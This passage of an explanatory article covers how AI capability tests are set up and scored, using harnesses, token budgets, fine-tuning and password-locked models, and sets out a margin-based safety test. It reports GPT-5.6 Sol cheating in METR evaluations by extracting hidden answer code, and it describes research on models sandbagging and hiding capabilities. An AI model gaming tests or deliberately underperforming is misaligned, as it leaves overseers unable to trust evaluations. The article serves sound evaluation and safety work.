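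OpenAI had explained much of this effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with its explanation.

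ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness.

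Astra isn't a small model and was tested on puzzle games, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much a small model would gain on support emails. But a company can avoid the problem by testing every candidate in the harness it would deploy, with the settings the model's developer recommends.

### Eleven hours or 270

How testers score a run can matter as much as how they set it up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers.

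| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

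METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

How to score cheating depends on what the score is for. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it doesn't produce any. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do against its operator's wishes can't dismiss the same attempts so easily, since finding and extracting hidden code is also an ability. But the "over 270 hours" figure doesn't measure that ability, because it is the time a person takes to solve the task honestly, and a shortcut may have been easy.

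### Larger token budgets

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens or steps. This used to make little difference because models soon got stuck. In March 2026, however, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in a study with the company Irregular. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

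An attacker could afford this, since AISI's average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The cost is a bigger obstacle for testers, who have to run many tasks many times each.

A low token limit reduces scores most on the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon in hacking rose from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition.) No model completed AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an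 earlier AISI study of two simulated attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Other kinds of work respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six leading models far more tokens than published tests usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

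| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
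| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI puts the gain on software tasks at about 25 per cent when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget over 600 times larger produced almost no gain. AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

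A model that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. But its success rate hardly changed as the budget grew, so it was probably using the tokens unproductively.

Newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a fixed limit understates the capability of the newest models most. If small models likewise gain less than large ones, tests with low limits make the gap between them look smaller than it is. But these studies compared generations of leading models and didn't isolate the effect of size.

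### Improvements without retraining

People have known for some time that a finished model can improve a great deal without expensive retraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use tools, asking it to reason step by step and having it choose among several answers. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

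gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute needed to train an equally good model without the improvement. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

Better elicitation can make a small model good enough, but the small model may still use more compute than a large one, as two of the examples show. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. The reviewers estimated that this did not increase its inference compute, so it also used less compute than GPT-3. In the other example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical problem and a verifier picked one. It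 beat a 175-billion-parameter model, but the method multiplied its inference compute by about 200, so it used about seven times as much compute per problem as the large model (200 × 6 / 175 ≈ 7).

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They took their figures from the papers that introduced the methods, and such papers tend to report successes. Many of the gains applied only to a narrow kind of task, and the models are old.

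Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can afford to add tools to one or fine-tune it, so a model's developer can't foresee everything people will get it to do. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

### Fine-tuning as a test

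If a few prompts fail to bring out an ability, testers can fine-tune the model on examples of the task and see whether the ability appears. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this works. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from testers who don't know a prompt that brings it out.

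Testers rarely know which abilities a model has but doesn't show, so the researchers built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also unlocked abilities on other groups, and sometimes abilities locked with a different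 password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when no good demonstrations were available but good answers could be recognised.

One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a model that can program after seeing one must already have had the ability. With thousands of examples, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. This distinction doesn't matter when estimating the most a malicious user could get out of an open-weight model, because that user can fine-tune it too.

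Fine-tuning still misses some abilities. It is less reliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to write if the model's hidden abilities exceed their own. It also doesn't measure what the model would gain from tools, agent software or a very large fine-tuning run. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cautions that password-locked models have turned out to be easy to unlock, so success with them may be due more to the weak lock than to the method.

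### Models that underperform in tests

The problems described so far are testers' mistakes, but a model can also underperform because of how it behaves in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities. This could happen because the model reasons strategically, because its developer wants to fool inspectors, or because faulty training unintentionally caused it. A model that sandbagged only in tests would need evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from real use, though a model could have this ability without sandbagging.

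Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's activations, to separate test prompts from real ones, and found a stronger signal in larger models. But they left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern, because of concerns that those models had seen test material in training.

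*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) includes Qwen again and tests more sizes within each family. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 when the probe does no better than chance and 1 when it separates the prompts perfectly. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.71 in the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test.

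Manek also asked the models whether each prompt came from a test. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 77 per cent of the time and the 27-billion-parameter one 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the strongest internal signal of all, yet its answers were no better than guesses. So a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that researchers can find in it, and smaller models aren't always less aware of tests. All of these models are far behind current leaders such as GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment.

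The ability to underperform on request may depend more clearly on general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular score. Models that reasoned and followed instructions better were more susceptible to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This is a modest reason to trust tests of small models more, although these models were following instructions, which is very different from deciding to underperform.

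Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is hard to detect at present. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is slightly worse than chance.

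Removing the sandbagging was much easier. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, though training on other tasks did not. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't reliably show that a model had been. But a tester who wants to know the most a model can do can use the higher score without settling that question. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to fix this way than password-locked ones. A company that can reach a closed model only through its provider's website can't use the method.

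### A minimum for the task and a maximum for danger

These cases suggest that a company needs two different results from its tests. Let u be a way of using model m, including the prompt, tools, harness, token budget and any fine-tuning, and let u₀ be the way in which the company will use it. Let p(m, u) be performance on the task and D(m, u) some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. U is the set of all the ways in which people who can reach the model might plausibly use it. The model is sufficient if

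p(m, u₀) ≥ τ

and safe enough if

D(m, u) ≤ δ for every u in U

where δ is the most dangerous ability that the company will accept. To show sufficiency, the company has to find only one way of using the model that works. If the lower end of the confidence interval for that score reaches τ, better elicitation can't overturn the result. To show safety, it has to rule out every way in U, and it can try only a few. The highest score it finds is a lower bound on what the model can do, when it needs an upper bound. It therefore has to add a margin for what it hasn't tried.

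Suppose a software company wants a model to find security flaws in its own programs. It requires the model to find at least 60 per cent of the flaws (τ) and to complete at most 20 per cent of a set of simulated attacks (δ). With invented results:

| Model | Flaws found (lower bound) | Attacks completed in the best set-up tried | Margin | Attacks (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52% | 8% | 6 points | 14% |
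| Medium | 66% | 17% | 10 points | 27% |
| Large | 78% | 35% | 15 points | 50% |

No model passes both tests. The small one isn't good enough, and the other two may be too dangerous. Without the margin, the medium model would have passed. The company could try to raise the small model's score with a better harness, but it would have to repeat the attack test in that harness, since whatever helps the model find flaws may also help it exploit them. It could also use the medium model under tight restrictions, or leave the work to people.

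Conflicts like this arise mainly when the task requires skills similar to the dangerous ones. Sorting emails doesn't require hacking skills, so the email company will probably find a model that passes both tests. If dangerous abilities grow with general ability, the smallest sufficient model also leaves the most room for error below δ. This is a better safety argument for the rule than the claim that small models are harmless.

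Testers sometimes have to score a single run twice, once on its last answer and once on its best. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to a question and counted it as solved if any answer was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient would receive the last answer, so testers should use that one to judge sufficiency. For safety, they should count the best attempt, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. Repeated answers also help more with feedback, adding 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each one was right, but 9.3 when it wasn't.

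Extra compute may not help attackers and defenders equally. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger token budgets raised success on hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive investigation. A company that tested only the defensive work would see no meaningful benefit from more tokens and would not learn how much they could help an attacker.

### How large a margin

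One objection to a margin for untried methods is that it has no natural limit. Someone can always imagine a better prompt, another tool or ten times as many tokens. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out. A cautious enough tester could therefore reject every model, including ones much safer than the people or software they would replace.

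The reply is that testers can base the margin on gains that they have measured. McFadyen and colleagues give a convenient formula for how fast a score is still rising when the test stops. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, the slope is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model completes 24 per cent of attacks with 25 million tokens and 27 per cent with 50 million, g is about 10. For an attacker who might spend ten times as much, the margin is 10 points and the upper bound 37 per cent, before allowing for chance. A hundredfold budget would need a margin of 20 points. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, and in that case the margin for extra tokens can be very small.

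The choice of U also keeps the margin reasonable. A developer that publishes a model's parameters has to consider that anyone could fine-tune it. The email company has to consider only what its staff, its customers, or someone who sends it a malicious email could do with its copy, and none of them can fine-tune the model by emailing customer support.

Measured margins also have weaknesses. An average gain can be too low for a particular model. On FrontierMath, the average was 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0, so a tester should look at the largest gains among comparable models. The slope may also change beyond the tested range. And a margin for tokens doesn't cover a better harness. At low reasoning effort, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 80 points when ARC Prize changed harnesses, and no curve drawn from the Standard results would have predicted that. Testers should therefore vary the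 harness and fine-tune the model where they can, and use the margin to cover what they can't test. Even then, the upper bound reflects only the methods known at the time, so testers should repeat the test rather than add an unlimited margin.

### Testing again after deployment

People may keep finding new ways to use a deployed model for years, even if its parameters stay the same. Better methods can also change testers' estimates of existing models. In tests limited to 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the hacking time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months. When it used 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

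AISI also points out that falling prices let more people afford large budgets. For any one model, this effect is probably slow, since Zhu found that the posted price of an existing model fell by only 7 per cent a year. If token prices fall at that rate and the slope g is 10, an attacker with a fixed sum of money gains about 0.3 percentage points a year. New harnesses, tools and fine-tuning methods can add far more in a day.

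A company should therefore repeat the safety test at regular intervals and whenever the ways people can use the model change. If the email company plans to let its model look up customers' accounts, it should test the model with that tool before switching the tool on. A new harness, a much larger token budget and a published method for getting round the model's restrictions are equally good reasons to retest. These are also good times to retest small models the company rejected, since one may now be good enough.

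If the new test shows that the model has become too dangerous, the company can remove a tool, lower the token limit or withdraw its own copy. A developer that has published the parameters has no such option, so its safety margin at release has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model for as long as they keep using it.
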